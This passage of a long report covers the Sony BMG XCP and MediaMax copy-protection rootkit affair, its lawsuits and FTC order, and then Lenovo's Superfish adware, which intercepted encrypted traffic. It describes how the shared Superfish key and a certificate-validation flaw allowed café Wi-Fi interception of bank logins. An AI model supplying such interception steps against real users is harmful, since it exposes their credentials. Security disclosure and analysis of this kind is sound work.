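A malicious site could have done the same with harmful code. People who had started the removal procedure but never finished it were vulnerable too, because the control came with the second form. In Freedom to Tinker's *Don't Use Sony's Web-based XCP Uninstaller* (mid-November 2005), Felten and Halderman warned readers not to use the tool, which they considered a far greater risk than the rootkit.

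SunnComm's uninstaller for MediaMax had almost the same flaw. Its ActiveX control contacted whatever address a web page supplied and asked the server there to approve a key. It then downloaded and ran a program from a second address that the server sent back. An attacker who ran the server could approve any key and send any program. SunnComm had digitally signed the control, so customers could confirm that it was authentic, but the control did not check the signature of anything it downloaded. Halderman and Felten believe such a check would have prevented the attack, as would an ordinary downloadable uninstaller. They suspect the vendors chose ActiveX to be able to change or withdraw the tools later.

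Sony BMG also released a patch for the flaw in MediaMax's file permissions. The patch made the same unsafe version check as MediaMax's installer, so if an attacker had already altered the file, installing the patch triggered the attack it was meant to prevent. The companies eventually replaced the patch and both uninstallers with safer versions.

### Whether XCP was a rootkit or malware

First 4 Internet disputed both labels. Its chief executive, Matthew Gilliat-Smith, called the controversy a "storm in a teacup" in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *Sony BMG's DRM provider does not rule out future use of stealth*. He said XCP was benign content protection, that its cloaking was only "similar to a rootkit," and that antivirus companies had used the same method for years. He told The Christian Science Monitor that the issue was intent and that nobody had meant to create a security problem.

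Tom's Hardware partly supported him, arguing that a rootkit in the technical sense must also open a hidden connection to a remote computer, which Russinovich had not accused XCP of doing. But the hacker magazine article it cited defined a rootkit as a program for controlling a machine's behavior, often to hide something else such as a back door. By that definition, the back door is separate from the rootkit. XCP's cloak also meets the usual definition of a rootkit, since it worked even against administrators.

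It is harder to say whether XCP was malware, because that term usually implies a harmful purpose. In F-Secure's first public statement, *The "Sony rootkit" case* (2005), Hyppönen wrote that DRM software "is not malicious" but that viruses could use XCP to hide from up-to-date antivirus software. Computer Associates, a software company, classified XCP as a Trojan, meaning that it had a hidden purpose. Others in the industry preferred the vaguer term "potentially unwanted program."

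Microsoft waited until November 13 to announce that its security tools would remove the cloak. In *Sony rootkit signatures now available*, Allred and Mador (2005) then named it WinNT/F4IRootkit, after First 4 Internet. The tools targeted the cloaking component, not the copy protection it hid.

In *Real Story of the Rogue Rootkit* (2005), security expert Bruce Schneier criticized most of the antivirus industry for missing the software and then for acting slowly after Russinovich exposed it. He argued that the rootkit seemed legitimate only because of who published it. He told MIT Technology Review that if companies imitate malware, security programs must tell "good" malicious code from "bad." A program that scans files cannot determine why a company used a hiding technique, even if it recognizes the technique.

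Gilliat-Smith was right that security companies also used cloaking. Symantec's Norton software hid the folder where it kept backups of deleted files, so that users would not erase them by accident. Kaspersky's antivirus program hid data that it attached to files. Russinovich considered these cases very different from XCP, because the cloaking was meant to help the customer, and the programs were visible, received updates and were easy to uninstall. He still advised against cloaking, since other software could exploit it even when it was well meant. In a January 2006 post hosted by Microsoft (2006), he wrote that the industry was only then debating a formal definition of "rootkit". In the meantime, he had agreed to use "rootkit-like" for cloaking intended to benefit the consumer, but he continued to call Sony BMG's software a rootkit.

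### How copyright law delayed publication

Felten and Halderman were already studying Sony BMG's discs before Russinovich published his post, but they had to divide their time between the research and long discussions with lawyers about the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Mulligan and Perzanowski say the resulting delay left millions of people at risk for weeks longer than necessary. Both had direct knowledge of the delay but were not neutral observers, because Mulligan directed the Berkeley law clinic that represented the two researchers and Perzanowski advised them as a student there.

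The DMCA prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works and distributing tools designed mainly for circumvention. A researcher checking whether copy protection is dangerous will probably have to disable some of it. Publishing the details might help others do the same, and releasing a removal tool to the public would be riskier still. Halderman and Felten thought the manual removal of XCP would be easy to automate, but Mulligan and Perzanowski believed that distributing such a tool would almost certainly prompt a legal claim.

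Both researchers had received threats before. In 2000 Felten's team broke a digital music watermark in an industry group's public challenge, and then faced legal threats under the DMCA. He asked a court to declare the research lawful, but the court dismissed the case after the recording industry said it did not plan to sue. In 2003 SunnComm threatened Halderman over his paper on MediaMax, then publicly backed down after heavy criticism.

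Mulligan and Perzanowski doubt that a suit over the Sony BMG research would have succeeded. Some courts required a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement, and the researchers were not trying to copy music. One appeals court had also held that the law does not protect a measure that blocks one route to a work but leaves another open. Anyone could play an XCP disc without restriction on a stereo or a Mac.

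The DMCA exempts some security testing, but it was unclear whether the exemption applied to the researchers' work. It covers good-faith testing that involves access to "a computer, computer system, or computer network", which might not include the protection on a music CD. The testing must also be for the benefit of the computer's owner, whereas the researchers wanted to warn the public. The cost of defending against even a weak claim was enough to make them cautious.

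Russinovich published, although he told eWeek that he was reluctant to discuss how the DRM worked because he feared prosecution under the DMCA. F-Secure, by contrast, said it waited because the uninstaller was unfinished and disclosure might alert virus writers.

### The recall and the measured harm

Sony BMG announced on November 11 that it would stop making XCP discs. Three days later it said it regretted the inconvenience to customers and would exchange their discs. Customers could mail in an XCP disc and receive one without the software, with free shipping both ways, according to the company's notice in HITS Daily Double. Sony BMG also offered them the albums as MP3 files, a format with no copy protection.

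The company recalled the unsold discs as well, but New York investigators still found some in stores in late November. Mulligan and Perzanowski put the cost of the recall at about $6.5 million in return fees and manufacturing, or roughly $1.40 for each of the 4.7 million discs, not including lost sales. Sony BMG never officially recalled its MediaMax discs, although it stopped making them in December.

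The best estimate of XCP's spread comes from a survey by Dan Kaminsky, an independent security researcher in Seattle, who found signs of the software on more than half a million networks in 131 countries. Schneier described the figure as half a million infected computers and compared the outbreak to the worst internet worms. The number of computers could have been higher, since one network can contain many. But unlike a worm, which copies itself from one computer to the next, XCP reached only computers in which somebody had played a disc.

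The effect on sales depended on where people shopped. According to Mulligan and Perzanowski, the Van Zant album ranked 887 on Amazon's music chart on November 2. It fell to 1,392 the next day, after customers warned about XCP in their reviews, and to 25,802 by Thanksgiving weekend. In physical stores, where shoppers saw no such reviews, sales barely changed. This suggests that buyers cared about the hidden software if they learned of it before paying. The evidence is limited because it covers one album and a chart position is not a sales figure. The recall had also begun by Thanksgiving, so the last drop may be partly because the album was hard to buy.

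Some of Sony BMG's artists objected publicly. My Morning Jacket, whose album *Z* had MediaMax, burned more than a hundred copies without it and sent them to fans. By the end of 2006, no major label was releasing copy-protected CDs. The rootkit was only one reason, since EMI dropped copy protection amid concerns that it was not slowing piracy.

### Why users were angrier than usual

Popular programs often have security flaws, and users normally complain a little and install the update. Halderman and Felten asked why people were so much angrier about the Sony BMG CDs. Part of their answer is that a music CD does not need software. Users accept that an email program may contain mistakes because it has to be complex. Buyers of these CDs had not wanted a program, and they knew Sony BMG had chosen to add one.

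Many of the problems were also deliberate, including the rootkit, MediaMax's installation without consent, the lack of uninstallers and the players' contact with servers. Halderman and Felten argue that people might forgive a programming error but will not forgive a company that knowingly puts their security at risk.

The vendors also made real errors, but their determination to keep the software installed made those errors worse. MediaMax kept undoing users' corrections to its file permissions, and the vendors relied on ActiveX apparently because they wanted to control their uninstallers. Some users concluded that Sony BMG and its vendors had put their own business ahead of customers' security, and stopped giving the companies the benefit of the doubt.

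## The Sony BMG lawsuits and the FTC order

Customers began suing Sony BMG within ten days of Russinovich's post. State governments and the FTC followed, and the FTC made its order final on June 28, 2007. Sony BMG settled all the cases described below, so none produced a ruling on whether its conduct was illegal. The cases still show what lawyers and regulators thought was wrong with the discs.

### Texas and its spyware law

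On November 21, 2005, Texas became the first state to sue Sony BMG. Attorney General Greg Abbott sued under the state's new Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act, and Reuters reported that the suit was the first under that law. Sony BMG said on its website that it had recalled all the affected discs. But Abbott's investigators had bought many titles in Austin stores as late as the evening before the suit, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Abbott Brings First Enforcement Action In Nation Against Sony BMG* (2005).

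The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2005) accused the company of three violations of the act:

- changing the name, location or other designation of software to keep the owner from finding and removing it
- using random or intentionally deceptive names for files and folders to avoid detection and removal
- misrepresenting how far a buyer needed to install software in order to play music

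The charges about names and locations targeted the hiding itself, so Texas did not have to show that the packaging had misled anyone. Abbott's office pointed out that the discs did not need the cloaking driver, aries.sys. An owner who deleted or renamed it could see XCP's files and play the disc as before. In the petition, the office also objected to the hidden folder's location inside System32, where Windows keeps its own files. An owner who found the folder might have mistaken its contents for part of the operating system.

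The misrepresentation charge had weaker support. Texas alleged that the license agreement sometimes did not appear, and that buyers could then play the disc in Windows Media Player without Sony BMG's software. Halderman and Felten had found that XCP's extra data track normally blocked such players, so the state might have had trouble proving this at trial.

Texas asked for $100,000 per violation. In *Premature Victory Declaration?*, a blog post written soon after the suit, Russinovich assumed that each Texan who had installed XCP would count as one violation and expected several thousand. At that rate, 3,000 installations would have cost Sony BMG $300 million. A month later Abbott added claims under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, including one that Sony BMG had misrepresented the quality of its goods, according to The Austin Chronicle.

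The two sides settled on December 19, 2006, for much less. Virus Bulletin's *Sony rootkit settlement costs escalate* reported combined payments of $1.5 million to Texas and California. California received $750,000, which leaves $750,000 for Texas. That equals the maximum penalty for seven and a half violations.

Accounts of the Texas terms differ. The Austin Chronicle reported that Sony BMG could no longer sell any CD with content protection software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had reviewed the agreement, said that if Sony BMG used DRM in the future, it would have to give customers detailed information before and after the sale, provide an easy uninstaller and notify them of security flaws. EFF's version is more likely to be right, since these conditions would be pointless if the company could not use DRM at all.

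### The class action in New York

Customers filed class actions across the country. They sued Sony BMG and the two companies that had developed the software, SunnComm and First 4 Internet, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sony BMG to settle rootkit lawsuits*. EFF and Texas sued on the same day. The national case was in federal court in New York, and Russinovich served as an expert for Scott Kamber, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

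The parties had settled by December 28, 2005, less than two months after the rootkit became public. The settlement covered anyone who had owned or used a disc with XCP or MediaMax since August 1, 2003, except Sony BMG's employees, resellers and distributors, according to BetaNews' *Preliminary Settlement Filed in Sony Suit* (2005). Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald gave final approval in May 2006.

The settlement continued Sony BMG's existing exchange program for XCP discs. People who returned one could also choose between two further benefits, which EFF listed as:

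- $7.50 in cash and one free download from a list of about 200 titles
- three free downloads from the same list

The extra benefits were meant to get the discs out of circulation quickly. If the buyers of all 3 million XCP discs had chosen the cash, Sony BMG would have paid $22.5 million. MediaMax buyers received no cash but could download an unprotected copy of the album they had bought and one other album, according to InformationWeek's *Sony BMG Rootkit Settlement Proposal Submitted To Court*. The magazine expected Apple's iTunes to be one of the three download services, even though Sony BMG's protected discs had not worked directly with the iPod.

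Sony BMG also agreed to stop making discs with either system and to give up several restrictive terms in its license agreement, according to EFF's *Customers Will Get Compensation for Flawed Copy-Protection*. The company could use new content protection software only after at least one independent expert concluded that it created no "confirmed security vulnerabilities," Mulligan and Perzanowski report.

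### The state settlements

The states later obtained compensation for people who had damaged their computers while trying to remove the software, which EFF said went beyond what the private plaintiffs had won. The states also extended the class action benefits through June 30, 2007.

California filed its complaint and its settlement together on December 19, 2006. The complaint accused Sony BMG of false advertising, unfair competition and, under section 502 of the state's penal code, unauthorized access to computers. The California Attorney General argued that XCP and MediaMax were "unauthorized software" because Sony BMG had put them on computers without the owners' informed consent.

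Sony BMG paid $622,000 in penalties and $128,000 in costs, which the attorney general shared equally with the Los Angeles district attorney. It also agreed to refund up to $175 in repair costs to Californians who had damaged their computers by trying to remove XCP. About 450,000 Californians had bought discs covered by the refunds, but nobody knew how many had damaged a computer, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* (2006). Claimants had to document their expenses, swear to them under penalty of perjury and give up any other claims against the company.

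The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2006) contains the detailed rules. It prohibits Sony BMG from hiding DRM files so that a user cannot find them by "standard and ordinary methods," which exclude any method that requires the command prompt. Without that exclusion, Sony BMG might have argued that XCP's folder was not hidden, because Russinovich had been able to enter it by typing its name at the command prompt.

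The judgment also sets out what a license agreement for DRM must look like:

- It appears before any software installs, in English and Spanish.
- A bold outlined box at the top describes what the software does and how it limits use of the disc.
- The buttons to accept or reject come at the end, where the user cannot click them before having a chance to review the whole text.
- The text states how much of the computer's resources the software may use when the disc is not in use.
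- It also states what information the disc may send over the internet.

An independent reviewer must check the agreement for clarity before Sony BMG adopts it, and a computer security expert must approve the software. On newly released discs, the user must authorize each internet connection separately.

Later that week Sony BMG settled with 39 more states, led by Massachusetts, and the District of Columbia for $4.25 million. The 13 states that had started the process received $316,538 each and the others $5,000 each, according to Digital Trends. According to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces Settlement Over Hidden Software CDs* (2006), the agreement barred XCP and MediaMax by name and required the company to destroy MediaMax 5.0 discs in wholesale stock.

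Sony BMG paid the states $5.75 million in total, according to Virus Bulletin. That is about 34 cents for each of the 17 million protected discs it had sold, and less than the estimated $6.5 million cost of the XCP recall.

### The four FTC charges

The FTC announced its own settlement on January 30, 2007. Its chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, said in the agency's *CDs' Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks* that "installations of secret software that create security risks are intrusive and unlawful." The FTC issued the final complaint and order that June.

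The charges are in paragraphs 17 to 20 of the complaint. They do not all cover the same software:

| Paragraph | Charge | XCP | MediaMax 5.0 | MediaMax 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Deception: undisclosed software and limits on use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | Deception: undisclosed data transmission | Yes | Some discs | No |
| 19 | Unfairness: installation without adequate notice and consent | Yes | Yes | No |
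| 20 | Unfairness: software that users could not find or remove | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In paragraph 17, the FTC argued that by selling a CD, Sony BMG represented that people could use it on a computer in the usual ways, namely to listen, copy for personal use and move songs to a portable player. The company did not adequately disclose that the disc would install software, that the software allowed only three copies, or that songs would transfer directly only to players that used secure Windows formats or Sony's own ATRAC format. This is a half-truth theory, because the company's silence was misleading in light of what it had implied. The paragraph does not mention the cloak or any security flaw, so it would apply equally to a version of XCP without the rootkit.

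Paragraph 18 applies the same reasoning to the bundled player. Sony BMG implied that buyers could listen to the music on their computers, but it did not adequately disclose that the player contacted a server and could show promotional messages as a result. Some discs with this player had no copy protection, so the charge also covers discs outside the XCP and MediaMax dispute.

The FTC did not charge Sony BMG with breaking the license agreement's promise that the software would not collect personal information. Mulligan and Perzanowski suggest this may be because the agency had said in a children's privacy rule, its only official statement on the question, that an IP address is not personal information unless someone links it to other identifying details. Sony BMG could have argued that the promise was true. The FTC avoided that argument by charging an omission instead. Mulligan and Perzanowski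 consider this an important step because the agency's earlier privacy cases had centered on information that identifies individuals.

In paragraph 19 of its complaint, the FTC alleged that Sony BMG installed XCP and MediaMax 5.0 without adequate notice and consent, and that both exposed users to security risks. The risks came from XCP's cloak and a flaw in MediaMax 5.0's file permissions. The FTC alleged that these practices had caused, or were likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. Likely injury can satisfy the first part of that test, so the charge did not depend on an attack, and the FTC did not allege that an attacker had harmed anyone through either program. The charge does not cover MediaMax 3.0, presumably because the complaint identifies no security flaw in it.

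Paragraph 20 concerns what happened afterward, when users could not find or remove the software with reasonable effort and spent time and money trying. XCP was hard to find because of its cloak and its misleading name, "Plug and Play Device Manager." But the charge also covers MediaMax 3.0, which had no rootkit. It was missing from Add or Remove Programs and came without an uninstaller, and before December 2005 customers could get one only through a slow request procedure. The FTC evidently thought a company could unfairly keep software on a computer by these ordinary means. With MediaMax 3.0 included, the charge covers about 17 million discs, roughly twice as many as paragraph 19.

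The FTC was less clear about this in the analysis it published for public comment. It described the charge as concerning software that "made computers insecure" and named only XCP and MediaMax 5.0. The complaint is the better guide because the FTC said the analysis was not an official interpretation.

The cloak therefore supports only the two unfairness charges. Listing the copying limits on the package would have helped Sony BMG against paragraph 17, but not against the charge that buyers could not find or remove XCP.

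### What the order required

Much of the FTC's order is about disclosure. Sony BMG must state on the package that a disc will install software, how many copies the software allows and which players it supports. It must show the same information on the computer screen before installation, and the user must agree by clicking a button clearly labeled as starting the installation. If people who decline won't be able to play the disc on a computer, the company must disclose that in both places.

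Sony BMG must also disclose on screen that a disc will send information about a user over the internet, and obtain consent, before the disc does so. For discs it had already made, the company could not use the data for marketing and had to destroy it within three days.

Part VI prohibits content protection software that keeps a user from "readily locating or removing" it. The ban covers three methods in particular:

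- hiding or cloaking files and folders
- giving them random or misleading names
- misrepresenting the purpose or effect of files, folders or registry entries

A false label such as "Plug and Play Device Manager" would therefore violate the order even without a rootkit. Part VI also has no exception for users who agree to the hiding. Mulligan and Perzanowski conclude that Sony BMG may not install such software "regardless of the consent experience," and call this an important new baseline. But the order binds only Sony BMG. The FTC had also charged the company with giving inadequate notice, so it did not have to consider the case of a vendor that hid software with a buyer's informed consent.

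Under Part VII, Sony BMG may not install content protection software unless it provides "a reasonable and effective means" of uninstalling it. Uninstalling means removing everything the software added or later created and restoring whatever it changed. An uninstaller that left the CD drive disabled, as manual removal of XCP did, would not comply. The uninstaller may leave behind only the record of how many copies the user has made, since otherwise people could reset the copy limit by reinstalling. Sony BMG must disclose on the screen, before installation, that this record will remain, and the record must not interfere with the computer.

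The order included no fine. It required Sony BMG to pay up to $150 toward repairs for people who had damaged their computers by removing XCP, and to keep offering the benefits of the class settlement. It also allowed the company to release leftover MediaMax 5.0 discs to stores if the package disclosed the security flaw and gave a web address for a patch. That permission may have had little practical effect, because the agreement with the 39 states already required Sony BMG to destroy its wholesale stock.

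For five years after the last sale of a disc with such software, Sony BMG must keep any tests, studies or complaints that cast doubt on its statements about the software. The FTC can ask to see them.

### What the FTC declined to add

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, asked the FTC to strengthen the draft order. The FTC replied the day it finalized the order and accepted one small change, clarifying that Sony BMG could put the details of its copying limits on the front of the package.

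The group wanted Sony BMG to test all its software for security problems before release and send the FTC the results. The agency agreed that such testing was good business practice but refused to require it, because the complaint did not allege that failing to test was unfair. Sony BMG still had to arrange outside security reviews under the class settlement and the California judgment. Ten years after its Sony BMG decision, the FTC charged Lenovo with failing to take reasonable steps to assess the security of preinstalled software.

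The group also proposed extending the ban on cloaking to music that Sony BMG sold over the internet. The FTC declined because its investigators had found no sign of cloaking there. It could bring a new case if evidence of cloaking emerged. It also saw no need to prohibit Sony BMG from selling the data its players had collected, since the company already had to destroy the data.

The most important request for other software companies came from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which wanted Sony BMG to disclose important facts separately from the license agreement (EULA). The FTC had required this of Zango and DirectRevenue in two recent adware settlements. It replied that its Sony BMG order already achieved this in practice, because on-screen disclosures had to be "unavoidable." Only the first screen of a EULA is unavoidable, so a disclosure further down would not comply.

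But the agency declined to ban EULA-only disclosure for all companies. It explained that the requirement in the Zango case was "fencing-in relief," meaning a restriction that goes beyond the violation to keep a company from repeating it. A disclosure made only in a EULA might fail to correct a misleading claim made elsewhere, but it was not automatically insufficient. The FTC would judge each case by which facts mattered to consumers and what overall impression they received.

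### Whether a line in the EULA would have been enough

In late November 2005, Russinovich asked what would have happened if Sony BMG had mentioned the hidden software and the player's internet connection "somewhere deep within" the license agreement. He feared that this would have been just as unethical but legal in most states, including some with spyware laws.

Mulligan and Perzanowski largely agree with him about contract law. Sony BMG's agreement did disclose, though poorly, that the company could install and use back doors in its software. They consider this the agreement's greatest threat to security, but think courts would probably have enforced it. Courts generally expect people to read a document that creates legal obligations, and any documents it links to. Most courts do not ask whether the company designed the text to be understood.

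A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, but normally only if the process of making it was flawed and its terms are unfairly harsh. A hidden back door might count as harsh, but Sony BMG had obtained consent in the standard way, with a scrolling box and a button, and Mulligan and Perzanowski doubt that many courts would have objected. They do cite a stricter federal appeals court, which held that the process is necessarily flawed if the stronger party drafts a standard contract and the other can only accept or reject it.

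Mulligan and Perzanowski's deeper objection is that clicking a button is weak evidence of what a person understands. The XCP agreement was nearly 3,000 words long. It prohibited people from using the disc on an office computer and ended their rights to the music if they filed for bankruptcy or someone stole the disc. Few people read such documents. Even accurate and complete information often fails to influence users, who are usually focused on something else and tend to discount future risks when the benefit is immediate. Adding a sentence about a cloaking driver would probably have informed very few buyers.

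Consumer protection law is less favorable to a buried disclosure than contract law. A line in the EULA would not have answered the FTC's deception charges, because the agency objected to what Sony BMG had left off the package, and buyers saw the EULA only after paying. It would also have done little to answer paragraph 20, since a user who had read about the hidden files would still have had no safe way to remove them. It might have helped more against paragraph 19, which depends on inadequate notice and consent, but the FTC's letter suggests that the agency would have considered the overall impression and not just whether the EULA contained the disclosure.

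Russinovich may also have been too pessimistic about Texas. In the Texas Attorney General's account of the charges about names and locations, keeping owners from finding and removing software was a violation whether or not the company had mentioned the software. California's charge of unauthorized access was more vulnerable, because a user who clicks "accept" has arguably given permission. The company could not have used that defense against people who declined the agreement and got the MediaMax driver anyway.

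Mulligan and Perzanowski think Sony BMG probably did not realize its conduct was deceptive or unfair. The FTC's earlier cases had mostly involved adware bundled with a program the user wanted, while Sony BMG's discs had one program and one license agreement in the industry's usual form. This reading is generous to a company that hid software and made false statements in its agreement, but it supports their argument that deciding cases one at a time gives companies too little guidance.

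Mulligan and Perzanowski wanted the FTC to write guidelines based on research into how people make security decisions. One principle from that research is that a program should gain a power over the computer only through an action the user understands as granting it. Windows' autorun feature violated this principle by starting software as soon as someone inserted a disc. Mulligan and Perzanowski opposed a general ban on rootkits or DRM, partly because both have legitimate uses and partly because the next threat would probably involve some other technique.

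They also argued that independent experts must be free to examine software on everyone else's behalf. In November 2006 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant temporary exemptions from the DMCA, approved one that Felten and Halderman had requested. It let people bypass copy protection on CDs to investigate or fix security flaws. It was due to expire in October 2009 and did not allow researchers to distribute removal tools, which most owners would have needed.

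### What no court decided

The California, New York, Texas and FTC cases all ended without a trial. In California, the Los Angeles County Superior Court entered a final judgment, but with both sides' consent, before any evidence was taken and without an admission by Sony BMG. In New York, the judge approved a settlement without deciding who would have won.

No judge therefore ruled on whether XCP's cloak violated the Texas spyware law. Sony BMG could have argued that its driver only removed names from lists and did not change the "name, location, or other designation" of anything. Texas could have answered that the owner was as unable to find the files as if they had been renamed or moved. A court would also have had to decide how to count violations, and depending on the count, the penalty could have ranged from a small sum to hundreds of millions of dollars.

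The main questions in the FTC case also remained open. Sony BMG never had to contest the claim that selling a music CD implies a promise about copying it on a computer. No court decided whether a security hole is a substantial injury when few attackers have used it, or whether a company may hide software from a buyer who has knowingly agreed to it. Sony BMG gave up several of its license terms in the class settlement, so no court had to rule on whether they were enforceable.

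## How Superfish read encrypted traffic on new Lenovo laptops

Laptop buyers alleged in a class action that Lenovo began talks with Superfish in early 2014 about putting advertising software on its consumer laptops. This was less than seven years after the FTC finished its case against Sony BMG. The buyers also alleged that the companies agreed in June 2014 to share the profits, though some Lenovo executives had raised concerns about the program. A judge summarized the allegations in *In re: Lenovo Adware Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2016).

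Lenovo said it wanted to improve its customers' shopping and that the money from Superfish was insignificant. Superfish paid Lenovo between $200,000 and $250,000, according to court documents cited in *Superfish and TLS* (Dunn, 2017). That is at most about 33 cents for each of the more than 750,000 US buyers. The sum fits Lenovo's description, but it doesn't show how much Lenovo had hoped to earn from the agreement, which lasted about eight months.

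### How Komodia's tool became part of the program

Superfish based VisualDiscovery on WindowShopper, its existing ad program. Lenovo asked for several changes, the most significant of which, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, was that the ads had to appear in multiple browsers, including any the buyer installed later. An add-on works only in the browser it was written for, and Lenovo could not know which browsers its customers would choose. A program that handles a laptop's web traffic before it reaches any browser avoids this problem.

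Superfish licensed such a program from Komodia, an Israeli company. Komodia sold its Redirector, which it called an "interception engine", to developers who wanted their software to change web traffic. An extra module, SSL Digestor, let them change encrypted traffic too, according to *Komodia Redirector with SSL Digestor fails to properly validate SSL* (2015), a security notice from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

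Superfish told Lenovo that it was using Komodia's tool and warned that antivirus companies might flag or block the resulting software. The FTC alleged that Lenovo approved the tool without requesting or reviewing more information. The FTC did not suggest in its complaint that Superfish knew about the tool's security flaws or mentioned them. But the warning gave Lenovo good reason to ask why antivirus companies might object. The FTC said Lenovo could have found the flaws with readily available and fairly cheap measures.

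As with XCP, a large company had put its brand on software that a much smaller one had written. Lenovo contributed more directly than a careless licensee would have, because its own requirement about browsers led to the interception of encrypted traffic.

### One visit to a bank's website

Suppose the owner of one of these laptops wants to check a bank balance. The security researcher Filippo Valsorda, in *Komodia/Superfish SSL Validation is broken*, explains how Komodia's tool handles such a visit:

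1. The browser requests an encrypted connection to the bank. VisualDiscovery, which runs on the laptop as a proxy, or go-between, intercepts the request.
2. VisualDiscovery opens its own encrypted connection to the bank and receives the bank's real certificate.
3. It copies the certificate, replaces the bank's public key with a different one, and signs the copy with Superfish's root certificate.
4. The browser follows the signature to that root, which is on the laptop's list of trusted roots because VisualDiscovery put it there. The name on the certificate is the bank's, so the browser shows its usual padlock.
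5. The owner types a password. The browser encrypts it and sends it to VisualDiscovery, which decrypts it, encrypts it again for the bank and passes it on.
6. The bank's reply returns by the same route. On a shopping site, VisualDiscovery could add its ads at this point.

The traffic therefore passed through two encrypted connections, where the owner and the bank expected one, and was readable between them. The interception happened on the laptop, so the password did not have to pass through Superfish's servers.

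An owner could have noticed the substitution by opening the certificate's details, which named Superfish as the issuer, but the browser gave no reason to look. Google's Chrome also had a safeguard called pinning, which checks that certain websites use the expected keys. However, *Superfish-like Behavior Found Again with Komodia and PrivDog* (Sabin, 2015) points out that Chrome did not apply pinning to certificates that led back to a root certificate added to the computer.

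The connection from the laptop to the bank could also be weaker than the one the browser would have made. VisualDiscovery offered websites encryption methods that included some with 40-bit keys, according to slides by Rogers and Valsorda (2015), in *Superfish*. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker with modern computers to try them all. A well-run bank would have picked a stronger method from the list, but a careless site could have accepted one of these, even if the user's browser was up to date.

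### What the program could see and what it sent

VisualDiscovery could read everything that a browser sent or received, including passwords, Social Security numbers, medical information and webmail. It sent Superfish a smaller set of data:

- the addresses of the pages the owner visited
- the text next to images on shopping sites
- the name of the shopping site
- the laptop's IP address
- a unique identifier that Superfish had assigned to the laptop

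This was still much more than the album number and IP address that XCP's player had sent. Page addresses can show, for example, what illness someone is reading about, and the identifier let Superfish connect one laptop's visits over weeks or months.

The FTC did not allege that Superfish had collected passwords or bank details, but it noted when announcing the settlement that the company could have collected more than it did (FTC, 2017). The rest of an owner's traffic stayed private from Superfish only because the company chose not to collect it.

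### A certificate check that attackers could get around

The browser received only Superfish's copies of certificates, which always had a trusted signature, so VisualDiscovery had to check the originals. If it signed a copy of a forged certificate by mistake, the browser would accept the forgery.

Komodia had anticipated part of this problem. When a certificate failed its check, the tool still signed a copy but put "verify_fail" in front of the website's name. The name no longer matched the site the owner had asked for, so the browser showed a warning. Valsorda called this "clever," although the warning gave the wrong reason.

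The mistake was in how the tool treated alternative names. A certificate can list several websites, because one organization often runs many, and the browser accepts it for any site on the list. Komodia's tool changed the main name and left the alternatives alone. To imitate a bank, an attacker could therefore:

1. make a certificate with any name in the main field and the bank's name among the alternatives
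2. sign it without help from any trusted organization
3. intercept the owner's connection to the bank and present the certificate

The attacker's certificate would fail VisualDiscovery's check, and the program would change the main name on it. But the bank's name would still be among the alternative names, and the certificate would carry Superfish's trusted signature, so the browser would show the padlock. Valsorda called the flaw "catastrophic." The attacker didn't need to steal a key or know which Komodia-based program the owner had.

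There is some evidence that owners missed real warnings. EFF ran a research project that collected certificates from volunteers' browsers and, according to the FTC, found that owners of affected laptops had visited websites with invalid certificates and received no warning. This doesn't prove that anyone attacked them, since a certificate also becomes invalid when a website's operator forgets to renew it. Dunn reports that the project had recorded 44,000 certificates with Superfish's signature, but this is not a count of attacks, because Superfish signed certificates as part of its normal operation.

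### One private key for every laptop

VisualDiscovery had to sign a new certificate whenever an owner visited a new website, so it needed the root certificate's private key on the laptop. The PKI Consortium (2015), a certificate industry group, says that an organization that vouches for websites should keep such a key secure and offline. The original version of VisualDiscovery used the same private key on every laptop. Superfish encrypted the key, but the password was "komodia", the supplier's name.

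Robert Graham, head of the security firm Errata Security, extracted the key and published the password on February 19, 2015. He wrote on his blog, Errata Security (2015), that the work took him about three hours. The FTC put the time at less than one hour, perhaps because it counted only the time spent cracking the password. By either estimate, a competent reviewer at Lenovo could have done it in an afternoon.

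Anyone with the key could impersonate any website to all of those laptops. If Superfish had generated a different key on each laptop, an extracted key would have worked only against the laptop it came from.

Valsorda noted that VisualDiscovery also accepted certificates from the internet that its own root had signed. It could have rejected them all as forgeries, because no genuine website had one.

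### What an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network could do

On February 21 Graham described how he had used the key to build a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot. He added a Wi-Fi adapter to a Raspberry Pi 2, a palm-sized computer that cost about $35. Victims' laptops connected to the hotspot by Wi-Fi, and a cable connected the hotspot to the internet. This took him about three more hours. Companies commonly used the main program, sslsplit, for their own security.

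An attacker who controlled a café's Wi-Fi hotspot could intercept a customer's connection to a bank's website and present a certificate for the bank, signed with Superfish's key. The customer's laptop would accept the certificate, and the attacker could read the password before passing it on to the real bank.

Without a key like this, such an attack usually leaves clues. According to the PKI Consortium, these include a slightly different web address, a message that part of the page is not secure, and a warning about an untrusted certificate. With Superfish's key, the attacker could use the bank's exact address and trigger no warning.

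Rogers and Valsorda add that the root certificate could authenticate software as well as websites. The FTC also thought the shared key made it easier to trick owners into downloading malicious programs.

The attacker had to control a point between the laptop and the website, such as the hotspot or a router, so it was harder to attack hundreds of thousands of people at once than a few in one place. Some owners told the FTC that they had suffered bank or credit card fraud within months of buying their laptops, but card fraud is common and the complaint does not connect any case to Superfish.

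### The pop-up and the opt-out

The FTC alleged that Lenovo told buyers nothing about VisualDiscovery before they paid. According to the buyers in the class action, Lenovo's website did list other third-party software on the same laptops.

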